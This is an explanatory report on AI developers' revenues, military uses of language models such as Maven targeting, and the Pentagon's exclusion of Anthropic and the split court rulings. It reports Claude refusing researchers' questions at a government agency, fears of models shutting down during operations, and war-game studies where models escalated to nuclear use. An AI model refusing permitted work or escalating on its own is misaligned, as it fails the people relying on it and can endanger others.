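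The share falls again when calculated from actual sales instead of annualised revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI together took in $27 billion, or 5% of chipmakers' $517.7 billion. Over the first nine months, Anthropic took in $33 billion and OpenAI roughly $23 billion, assuming OpenAI made about $2 billion a month in the first quarter. A fourth quarter at the latest annualised rates would add $33 billion, bringing the year's total to just under $90 billion, also 5% of chip sales.

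High memory prices, however, make the developers look smaller relative to the chip industry. WSTS now expects memory sales of $1.02 trillion in 2026, partly because each chip costs more. Excluding memory, chip sales would be about $780 billion, and the developers would be a little over 11% as large. If memory prices fall back, the developers' relative size could double even if they gain no customers.

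These percentages compare the two industries' revenues, which should not be added together because much of what developers spend becomes the chip industry's income. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent about 59 cents on computing and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue. Much of that spending goes to cloud companies, which use it to recover what they paid for chips. Adding up Anthropic's revenue, the cloud company's rent and the chipmaker's sale would count some of the same money three times.

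Economists avoid this by measuring value added, which is revenue minus what a company buys from others. Anthropic had about $7 billion left in the third quarter after paying for computing and infrastructure, and its other purchases would have to be subtracted from that. OpenAI's value added may well have been negative in 2025, when it had revenue of $13.1 billion but paid Microsoft $10.6 billion for research and spent another $7.5 billion on serving customers. National statisticians would treat some of the research as investment, which would raise both companies' value added. Chipmakers' sales also exceed their value added, because they buy a good deal from others, but they don't spend more on supplies than they earn.

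Chip sales can also run far ahead of what AI users pay because data-centre owners buy chips upfront and earn the money back over several years. The research firm Gartner expects AI data centres to account for 36.5% of chip revenue in 2026, according to IT-Online's *Semiconductor revenue on track to hit $1,6trn this year* (2026). Based on Gartner's total, that is about $570 billion, more than six times the two developers' revenue.

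The sector's apparent size depends mostly on what is included. The cloud figures below scale up first-quarter 2026 cloud revenue for Amazon ($37.6 billion) and Google ($20 billion), as reported in City AM's *Big Tech results*. The figure for generative AI (models that produce text, images and other content) comes from the research group Exponential View, as cited in CFA UK's *The State of the AI Economy* (2026).

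| What the sector includes | Rough 2026 revenue | Compared with chip sales | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic only | $90 billion | 5% | Omits Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Chinese developers |
| All generative AI companies | $175 billion | 10% | Probably too low for 2026 |
| The two developers plus Amazon's and Google's cloud divisions | $320 billion | 18% | Includes ordinary cloud computing and counts developers' rent twice |
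| All of the above row plus chips for AI data centres | $890 billion | 49% | Counts some money three times, and compares chips partly with themselves |

In the Exponential View estimate, the whole industry's revenue grows by about 60% in 2026, from $110 billion. The two leading developers' revenue is growing about fivefold, so the estimate can be right only if everyone else's revenue falls from about $92 billion to $85 billion.

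The narrowest count is the fairest for judging whether model development is strategic in its own right, even though it leaves out Google's models, whose revenue the company doesn't report separately. The wider counts are large because they include chips and cloud computing. They are more useful for measuring how much of the economy now depends on continued AI investment.

### State money and private money

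Nearly all the money behind frontier models is private. The first makers of integrated circuits depended on government orders, but OpenAI and Anthropic grew by selling to businesses and consumers and by raising money from investors. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together are spending as much every 26 days as the $52.7 billion that the CHIPS Act spread over several years.

Sovereign wealth funds, which invest money on behalf of states, have taken part in several funding rounds. The companies rarely publish how much each fund put in, but the known investments in OpenAI's record $122 billion round in March 2026 put an upper limit on the state funds' share. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and the Japanese investment company SoftBank $30 billion each, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round*. Individuals put in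 more than $3 billion. That leaves less than $9 billion, or about 7% of the round, for all other investors, including the Abu Dhabi state fund MGX and several private investment firms.

MGX invested again in November, according to CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*. Singapore's GIC and the Qatar Investment Authority joined Anthropic's $13 billion round in September 2025, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation* (2025) reports. The largest state-linked share with a published amount is the $3 billion that Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, supplied to the $20 billion round in February 2026 for xAI, Musk's company before it merged with SpaceX. Across all these companies, states have probably provided less than a tenth of the new capital. The exact figure can't be calculated, partly because sovereign funds can now buy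 Anthropic's shares on the stock market.

Suppliers provide developers with much more money than states do. Amazon and Nvidia, which sell OpenAI computing power and chips, promised about two-thirds of its March funding round, although $35 billion of Amazon's share depends on OpenAI going public or reaching artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most kinds of work). Seven cloud and chip companies bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside its public offering, including $10 billion each from Google and Nvidia, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). Developers will spend some of this money on the suppliers' chips and computing power, so these sales are weaker evidence of demand than sales paid for entirely with money from the developers' customers.

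Investors have gained little control over Anthropic by spending on this scale. The shares that the seven suppliers bought generally carry no votes, and the seven founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A government therefore could not get a majority of those votes by buying shares on the market.

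## What armed forces and intelligence agencies use language models for

Armed forces are minor customers of the companies that build frontier models, whereas early chipmakers depended on government orders. In mid-2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). At its October 2026 rate of sales, Anthropic takes in more than $200 million every day.

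The Pentagon could come to depend on language model developers even as a small customer, as it did with chipmakers. It plans to spend far more on computers to run AI than it has promised the developers. For the 2027 fiscal year it wants close to $30 billion for AI supercomputers and the infrastructure around them, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). Secret work requires separate data centres that are cut off from other networks. Chatham House puts private investment in defence at more than $48 billion in 2025, with AI and drone companies driving the growth, but that total covers much besides language models.

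### Office work

Armed forces use language models mostly for desk work. GenAI.mil, a secure platform for unclassified tasks, opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that staff use it to write job descriptions and the reports they must send Congress every year. They load the relevant papers and the model writes a draft, which he said cuts the work from 200 hours to five. A person still chooses the papers, corrects the draft and is responsible for the result.

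The platform had 1.2 million users by April 2026, according to DefenseScoop (2026), and 1.7 million, more than half of a workforce of about three million, by the end of August, when the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok. Michael said in June that 1.5 million people were using AI every day. Later that month the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, made the weaker claim that 1.6 million people "have used" the platform, which would include anyone who tried it once. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use*, noted that nobody had yet shown whether the work was any good.

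Staff have also set up hundreds of thousands of agents, which are versions of a model with instructions and tools for a particular job. But GenAI.mil is well behind what civilians can buy. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official said they could get as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing connections to email and other software, not the quality of the military's models.

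### Summarising intelligence

Intelligence agencies collect far more than their analysts can read or watch. A language model can search a library of reports, summarise what it finds and answer questions about it. Pentagon officials often used one to compile the one-page briefs that go up the chain of command, according to a BBC story that MyJoyOnline republished as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*.

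Some of this work involves no secrets. *Generative AI and Military Applications*, from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, describes two US officers who used a model during an exercise to search public sources and write reports on foreign countries. The supplier, Vannevar Labs, had won a contract worth up to $99 million in November 2024. Models also help officials work out which secrets they may share with allies, a slow process governed by many rules.

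Analysts decide which sources to trust and whether a summary is right. They can catch an invented detail by checking it against the original report, but an omission is harder to catch, particularly for a commander who sees only the one-page brief.

### Planning and logistics

The Pentagon was testing five language models on secret data by July 2023, in exercises that included planning a response to a growing international crisis. In March 2025 its Defense Innovation Unit hired Scale AI for Thunderforge, a project to help headquarters plan operations across a whole region. The model drafts possible courses of action from intelligence, doctrine and the positions of forces, and commanders choose among them or reject them all.

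Michael gave a narrower example in June 2026, saying that once people have selected a target, AI can use the weather and the positions of American and allied forces to suggest when to strike it. He did not say how much of this a language model does. Older kinds of software have long handled such scheduling problems, which make up much of logistics: choosing routes, rotating staff, and predicting when equipment will need repair. A language model mainly lets people without programming skills use that software and combine its results.

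### Maven and the choice of targets

The best-documented use of language models in combat is through the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. Project Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to make computers search drone video. The News International's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* reports that Palantir's 2024 contract was worth up to $480 million and that the Pentagon raised the ceiling to $1.3 billion in May 2025. In March 2026 the deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven become a "program of record", which gives it stable long-term funding. The 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system.

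Maven puts video, satellite images, radar and reports on one map. Computer-vision models, trained to recognise objects, draw boxes around possible targets. An algorithm then ranks the aircraft or missiles that could strike each one by distance, time and fuel, and the user can order the strike from the same screen. None of this requires a language model. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says that adding language models lets users ask questions in ordinary English, and that a model can look for patterns in thousands of detections over time.

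People make decisions at several points in the targeting process, which Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) sets out:

1. A commander asks for options.
2. Intelligence staff build a database of possible targets, and a list of places such as schools that forces must not strike.
3. A specialist matches targets to weapons.
4. A lawyer advises on the consequences.
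5. Planners turn the database into a war plan.
6. Operations staff issue orders to units.

Pentagon policy requires people to select every target. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the Iran war, said that people would always make the final decision to shoot and that AI cut some work from hours or days to seconds, RTÉ reported.

The United States began striking Iran on 28 February 2026 and hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in 38 days. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that Maven's peak daily use of language models rose about 45-fold, to some 20 billion tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. CSIS estimates from earlier growth that Maven has about 80,000 users. If so, they averaged 250,000 tokens each on the peak day, as much as a heavy civilian user uses in a day. Automated agents probably account for much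 of this use.

Officials and reporters disagree about how far AI chose the targets. Michael said that specialists draw up target lists "independent of AI". According to The Decoder, the Washington Post reported that the system containing Claude suggested hundreds of targets, with coordinates and priority rankings. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) also cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets. Both accounts could be partly true if people compiled the lists before the war and software ranked and added to them after the war began. But Michael's statement is hard to accept as a description of the whole campaign.

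It is unclear which language models Maven was using. Cameron Stanley, who heads the Pentagon's AI office, said in a sworn court statement that xAI's Grok helped forces strike 2,000 targets in the first four days, according to C4ISRNET (2026). CSIS, writing after the strikes began, says Claude had supplied Maven's language abilities until then. Stanley's statement deserves less weight than an ordinary disclosure because he didn't explain what Grok did, and because the government filed it to help xAI defeat a lawsuit over pollution from its power plant.

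The first day's strikes included one on a girls' school in Minab that killed about 175 people. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base and was fenced off from it some time between 2013 and 2016, but American intelligence records apparently still listed it as part of the base. Defense One argues that Maven let staff process targets faster than they could check them. No published evidence shows that a language model picked the school, and out-of-date records caused deadly mistakes long before AI. But a system that works through a database in seconds also reaches its errors sooner, and the people approving targets can catch those errors only if they have time to check.

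The strongest evidence for Maven's value comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which an army targeting team of about 20 people matched the performance of a celebrated team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. Claude became available on classified networks only in November 2024, so it cannot explain that result. An anonymous official in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* credits language models with a further fivefold gain in targeting speed, but gives no measurements that an outsider could check.

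### Cyber defence and attack

Language models that write software well can also find security flaws in it. Defenders use them to find these flaws, propose repairs and pick out suspicious activity in network records. Staff decide which repairs to install. Attackers can use the same skills to break into networks, but commanders should decide which network to enter and what damage to risk.

Less is public about cyber operations than about any other use. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) mentions work with the military research agency DARPA to help cyber defenders. PubKGroup's *CYBERCOM's New AI Task Force Working Under 'Elite' Defensive Operations Unit* also places Cyber Command's AI group on the defensive side. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency, which both spies on foreign networks and protects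 American ones, was using Anthropic's Mythos model by May 2026. Mythos was withheld from public sale because of its cyber abilities. The government was by then trying to remove Anthropic from its systems, so if the report is right, the agency valued the model enough to make an exception.

### China and India

Evidence about China comes mostly from research papers, patents and press reports, which show more about what engineers want to do than about what soldiers use. MP-IDSA collects several examples. Six researchers, some from the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, adapted an early version of Meta's open-weight Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting decisions. In October 2024 another military institute applied for a patent on training a model with material from spies, satellites, intercepted signals and public sources.

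China's National Defence University has a "virtual commander" to which officers submit plans during exercises. The army has reportedly put DeepSeek's models into hospitals and training programmes, where mistakes matter less than in combat. According to Chinese reports, DeepSeek can link sensors to weapons in a fraction of a second. This claim warrants caution because a large language model usually takes longer than that to write a sentence, so specialised software would have to do the fastest parts.

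The Indian Navy is testing Samvaad.ai, a chatbot that retrieves information from large collections of data, which is a modest but typical military use of language models. MP-IDSA found that armed forces generally adapt commercial or open-weight models instead of building their own, because a new military model would be out of date by the time it was ready.

### How models behave in simulated crises

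Researchers have tested language models in war games, both as advisers and as national leaders. The results are a warning about using the models for planning in particular, though a war game differs from a real headquarters.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of the same model each run an imaginary country. They tested five models in three scenarios, which began with peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. On each of 14 simulated days, the countries chose from actions that ranged from talks to nuclear war. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

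Those models are now old, but tests of newer ones still give cause for concern. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against each other as leaders of nuclear powers. At least one model used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the 21 games. No model surrendered or gave the other side what it wanted. The models reasoned well about their opponents' intentions, so confusion alone doesn't explain the escalation. But each model had sole command and the games had no real consequences, whereas Pentagon policy puts people between a model and the use of weapons.

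*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), tests models in a way closer to how staff would use them. It asked seven models questions from 400 expert-written scenarios and recorded which option each recommended. Alibaba's Qwen2, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and a small Llama model recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did. A headquarters that switches models may therefore get more aggressive advice without asking for it, even if the new model is just as capable. None of the three studies measured whether officers plan better with a model than without one.

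### Would operations suffer without frontier models?

On 27 February 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use, the Pentagon gave itself six months to stop using Claude. The war with Iran began the next day. Palantir had built many of Maven's workflows around Claude and would have to rebuild some of its software, according to CNA's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*. In mid-March Stanley, a Pentagon official, said that even starting the change would take more than a month, as Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports.

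Michael told reporters that about 90% of classified work had moved to other models by 10 September, and that Maven had moved "months ago". But people familiar with the work told the BBC that Claude was still helping with intelligence and with operations against Iran in late September, and several described it as part of Maven. On 5 October, just over seven months after the order, the Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

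Seven months is a long time in a war, but much shorter than the decade or more that a country would need to copy advanced chipmaking. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster. He was defending his own department's decision, but he may well be right, since the replacements were newer. But the forces kept Claude while they prepared the change, so nobody learned how they would have managed if they had lost it in February.

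The Pentagon has since made it harder for any one supplier to cut it off. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) to put their AI on classified networks, including the most secret. Some of the companies were still settling details, and the Pentagon did not publish payments or starting dates. The president has also directed security agencies, in a memorandum summarised in the White House's *Fact Sheet*, to get models from several suppliers.

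Losing every frontier model at once would be more serious than losing one. *Trump DOJ supports Musk-owned data center in suit by NAACP* (E&E News) reports that the Justice Department told the court in the xAI case that only four cutting-edge models can support national security work, and only three are suitable for "mission-critical" operations. Stanley said that the Pentagon's ability to do its job would suffer if xAI could not keep improving Grok. Both statements served the government's case. The BBC's sources, who had no known motive of this kind, called Claude a critical tool for sorting through large amounts of information. The US military's own earlier chatbots, CamoGPT and NIPRGPT, also suggest that it would struggle to build a substitute itself.

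Maven's core is older than any language model in it, which is why Defense One calls Claude an add-on. China's army has been experimenting with open-weight models and apparently finds them at least somewhat useful. The Pentagon also included open-weight suppliers in its May agreements. Including them matters because the best open-weight models are Chinese, and American commanders are unlikely to want to use a Chinese model to plan a war.

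The answer differs by function. No public trial has compared frontier and older models on the same military work, so the judgements below are estimates from this evidence.

| Function | Effect of losing all frontier models | Would an older or open-weight model do? |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | Slower paperwork | Yes, for nearly all of it |
| Summarising intelligence | Analysts would get through less material | Mostly, with more errors to catch |
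| Planning and logistics | Fewer options and slower staff work | Yes for routine tasks, uncertain for complex plans |
| Choosing targets | Slower searches, though detection and weapon matching would continue | Probably |
| Cyber defence and attack | Fewer flaws found and repaired | Not against an opponent with a better model |

Frontier models therefore meet only half of the test of military dependence. American forces would probably perform markedly worse if they lost all their language models, given how heavily they used them against Iran. But they can replace any one developer within months, and for most tasks a model a year or two behind the frontier would restore much of the lost performance. Cyber operations are the likely exception, because an attacker with a better model can exploit flaws that the defender's model missed.

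## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that also keeps a supplier's products out of other contractors' defence work. It could have stopped buying Claude at any time without the label, and Anthropic repeatedly offered to help it switch away. Two federal courts have ruled on the designation and reached opposite results.

### The two exceptions

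The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the history of the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months. Anthropic's terms for military work were looser than its commercial terms. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a person making the decision.

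In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for office work. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into all of the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

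Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought Claude wasn't yet reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, given what a mistake could do. He also thought AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was never written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not have answered that objection.

Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, exchanged draft contract terms by email for three months. The emails stayed polite while both sides argued their case in the press. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account the government does not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He also said the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns.

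Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs, to get Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is a danger to military systems and the second that it is essential to them.

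Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon, over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, that would have stopped Amazon and Google, which both supply the Pentagon, from renting Anthropic the computers it depends on. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

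Officials completed the paperwork after the announcement. Michael wrote a four-page memorandum one working day later, on Monday 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received its formal notice the same day.

### The two statutes

Hegseth used two laws at once, both of which let officials exclude a supplier without the usual procedure for banning a contractor. An article on Mondaq, which republishes law firms' work, compares how the two laws define supply-chain risk. The main differences are below.

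| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A defence law prompted by fears in 2010 of attacks through the global technology trade | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who may use it | The head of the Pentagon | Executive agencies generally |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
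| Ruling on Anthropic | Unlawful (California, 27 August) | Lawful (D.C. Circuit, 25 September) |

Neither law was written for a supplier that openly says what its product may not be used for. Whether they cover such a supplier depends mainly on the general phrase at the end of each definition. One definition uses "subvert", which suggests hostility, particularly because the person doing it must be an adversary. The other uses "manipulate", which is more neutral but comes at the end of a list of things that saboteurs and thieves do.

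Anthropic challenged both designations on 9 March. It took the § 3252 case to Lin's court in San Francisco and the § 4713 case straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Employees of OpenAI and Google, retired senior officers, 149 former judges and others filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit case, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

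### Why Anthropic won in California

Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She read § 3252 as a law against hidden sabotage, but Anthropic had stated its terms openly and argued for them. In her view, being stubborn or asking awkward questions does not make a supplier an adversary.

The government's technical case had also failed by then. Michael had warned in his memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic produced unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and cannot see what users type. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly sabotage a later version. But the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new version, and the Pentagon decides whether to install it. The government conceded that Claude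 itself was no riskier than any other model whose inner workings are opaque.

Lin also found that the Pentagon had skipped steps meant to prevent misuse of the law. The Pentagon's own rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it instead. The law also requires the secretary to tell Congress which milder measures he considered and why they would not work, but Hegseth discussed neither in his letters to the committees.

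Lin's most serious finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for speaking, in violation of the First Amendment. Michael's memorandum listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk had risen. Hegseth had accused it of "arrogance", and Trump had called it a "radical left, woke company". The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the contract quietly. Lin did not believe this, partly because the two restrictions had been in force for two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling them a security risk. She also held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the government acted.

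The judgment did not oblige the Pentagon to buy anything. Lin called it "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

### Why it lost in Washington

In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while the case proceeded. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier might be enough to justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

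Those two judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, formed the majority on 25 September. Katsas accepted that Anthropic probably had good intentions, but held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as Huamani's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports. On this reading, training Claude not to do certain tasks, as Anthropic does, can count as manipulation even if Anthropic never changes the model after delivery. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because she was applying a different law.

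Two incidents were part of the case for excluding Anthropic. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, describes them as Claude refusing to answer researchers' questions at a government agency, and Anthropic asserting that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. Lin had the same record and considered the incidents much less serious. The agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic fixed the problem. In the other incident, an Anthropic executive had questioned an operation in a conversation with another supplier. Anthropic did nothing to stop the operation, and Amodei later told the Pentagon that he had no objection to it.

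Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought § 4713 requires malicious intent just as § 3252 does, so "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk Congress meant, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Her reading of the list is the more natural one, because a law that covered every supplier able to shape its own product would hardly need to mention sabotage. According to Steptoe, the majority answered that courts should resolve doubts about such a law in the government's favour when national security is involved.

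The courts also disagreed about the Constitution, so the wording of the statutes doesn't fully explain the split. The D.C. Circuit agreed that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and had been harmed, but found "no causal connection" between the two. It said the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. On the lack of warning, the court cited the urgency of the Iran war and Anthropic's chance to respond afterwards.

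The two courts reviewed different government actions, which helps explain the difference. Lin reviewed the president's order to every agency, Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings, and the § 3252 designation. The government conceded that no statute authorised the ban. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only an exclusion from Pentagon contracts, which looks much more like a customer's decision about what to buy. One could reasonably think the narrow exclusion was lawful and the wider campaign was retaliation, and that is roughly the state of the law for now.

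### After the rulings

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Such requests usually fail, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) gives this one better odds than most because of the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling. When Lin ruled in the California case, Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). The National Law Review, writing after the September decision, reported no further action in that case.

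The exclusion now in force is much narrower than the one Hegseth announced. Other federal agencies may use Claude. Defence contractors may generally use it for work unrelated to their Pentagon contracts, and must remove it from those contracts only when a contracting officer instructs them to in writing. Steptoe notes that, as of 19 October, the Pentagon had not posted the formal order it needs to apply the exclusion broadly.

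Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures would cost it 50–100% of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars in 2026. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it in alarm. Its revenue has since grown enormously, but that is weak evidence that the measures were harmless, since Lin's court had blocked most of them by the end of March. The growth does show that Anthropic could do without the Pentagon's own money, but the threat to its other customers was far more dangerous.

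### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's case concerns reliability and who decides how a model is used. Officers who build a plan around a tool need to know that it will work. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of over-constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail, as Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. Testing helps, but it cannot cover every request that people will make of a model in a war. Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of their limits. Anthropic may have offered this as flexibility, but for a military it means that an operation needing an exception must wait until a company executive answers the phone.

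The argument also has a democratic version. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* calls it "reverse regulation" when private firms dictate how public institutions may use a critical technology. Such restrictions are legal and common, but voters normally settle the rules on surveillance and war through the people they elect. Someone who agrees with both of Anthropic's limits might still object to a company setting them, because the next company's limits could be worse.

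All of this is a good reason to buy from someone else. The government responded that changing its own purchases would not remove Claude from products other contractors supply. That is a real problem, since the military used Claude partly through Palantir's software. But Michael never mentioned it in his memorandum, and Lin pointed out that ordinary procurement rules already cover unsuitable subcontractors.

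Anthropic's case starts from a seller's ordinary freedom to refuse terms. The company had never claimed a say over particular operations, and its limits applied to two uses it thought its product was unfit for. A manufacturer often knows best what its product can't safely do, and a government that punishes manufacturers for saying so will get fewer warnings. Thirty-eight AI specialists told Lin's court that the measures would discourage professional debate about the risks. A Lawfare commentary called the measures "simple and overt retaliation" but also advised Anthropic to refine its two limits, so one can support the lawsuit without thinking the company set those limits well.

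The D.C. Circuit's reading also covers many companies besides Anthropic. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether supply-chain risks now include a logistics company that won't send staff into a war zone without protection, or a cloud company that threatens to cut off a government that doesn't pay. Every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If that counts as manipulation, the Pentagon can probably exclude any of them, and avoiding exclusion then depends on staying on good terms with the secretary. This seems to me worse than the problem it was meant to solve.

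### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

On 5 June, while both cases were pending, Trump signed a general policy for AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) does not name Anthropic, but three of its provisions deal with problems the dispute had exposed.

- Several suppliers: agencies had 120 days to change their purchasing so that they could quickly take on the most advanced models from multiple companies. Trump blamed earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors".
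- No off switch: agencies must ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that forces depend on. Nor may anyone materially change one without the government's knowledge and approval.
- Termination: agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that have repeatedly shown a "pattern of conduct" at odds with the policy. This covers subcontractors too.

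Agency heads can grant exceptions to the termination rule for up to a year when national security requires it, and must report each one to the White House. Trump also ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days, and the memorandum prohibits unlawful surveillance. Neither provision settles the dispute with Anthropic over lawful uses.

The evidence in Lin's court indicates that Anthropic already complied with the ban on off switches, at least for models installed on Pentagon systems. The ban is more demanding for a developer that runs its model in its own data centre, where it can cut off access. It is less clear how the memorandum treats refusals trained into a model. A company that delivers a model with known limits has not disabled anything, but the memorandum also requires models to be "steerable", meaning that the government can shape their behaviour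 to suit its own objectives.

Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) predicts that these principles will become terms in government contracts. The termination rule gives officials a lot of discretion, since the memorandum does not define how many incidents make a pattern. Buying from several suppliers is the more useful measure, because it protects a commander if one supplier refuses, goes bankrupt or has a technical failure, and it does not require officials to judge whether a company is loyal.

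### Wanting the model without its maker

The government kept seeking Anthropic's technology throughout the dispute. Officials portrayed the company as a saboteur, but Hegseth's announcement required it to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months, which left its technology in military systems during a war. Trump threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it was unhelpful.

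Anthropic announced its cyber model Mythos on 7 April. It had briefed senior officials beforehand, and it later gave government partners access. On 17 April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together, and Anthropic described the talks as productive. According to news reports in the court record, the White House budget office began preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying it.

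About two months after the designation, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported that the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies bypass the designation and adopt Anthropic's new models. The one-year exceptions in the June memorandum would serve the same purpose. Lin treated these dealings as evidence that officials never really feared sabotage, but the D.C. Circuit thought they were too limited to matter.

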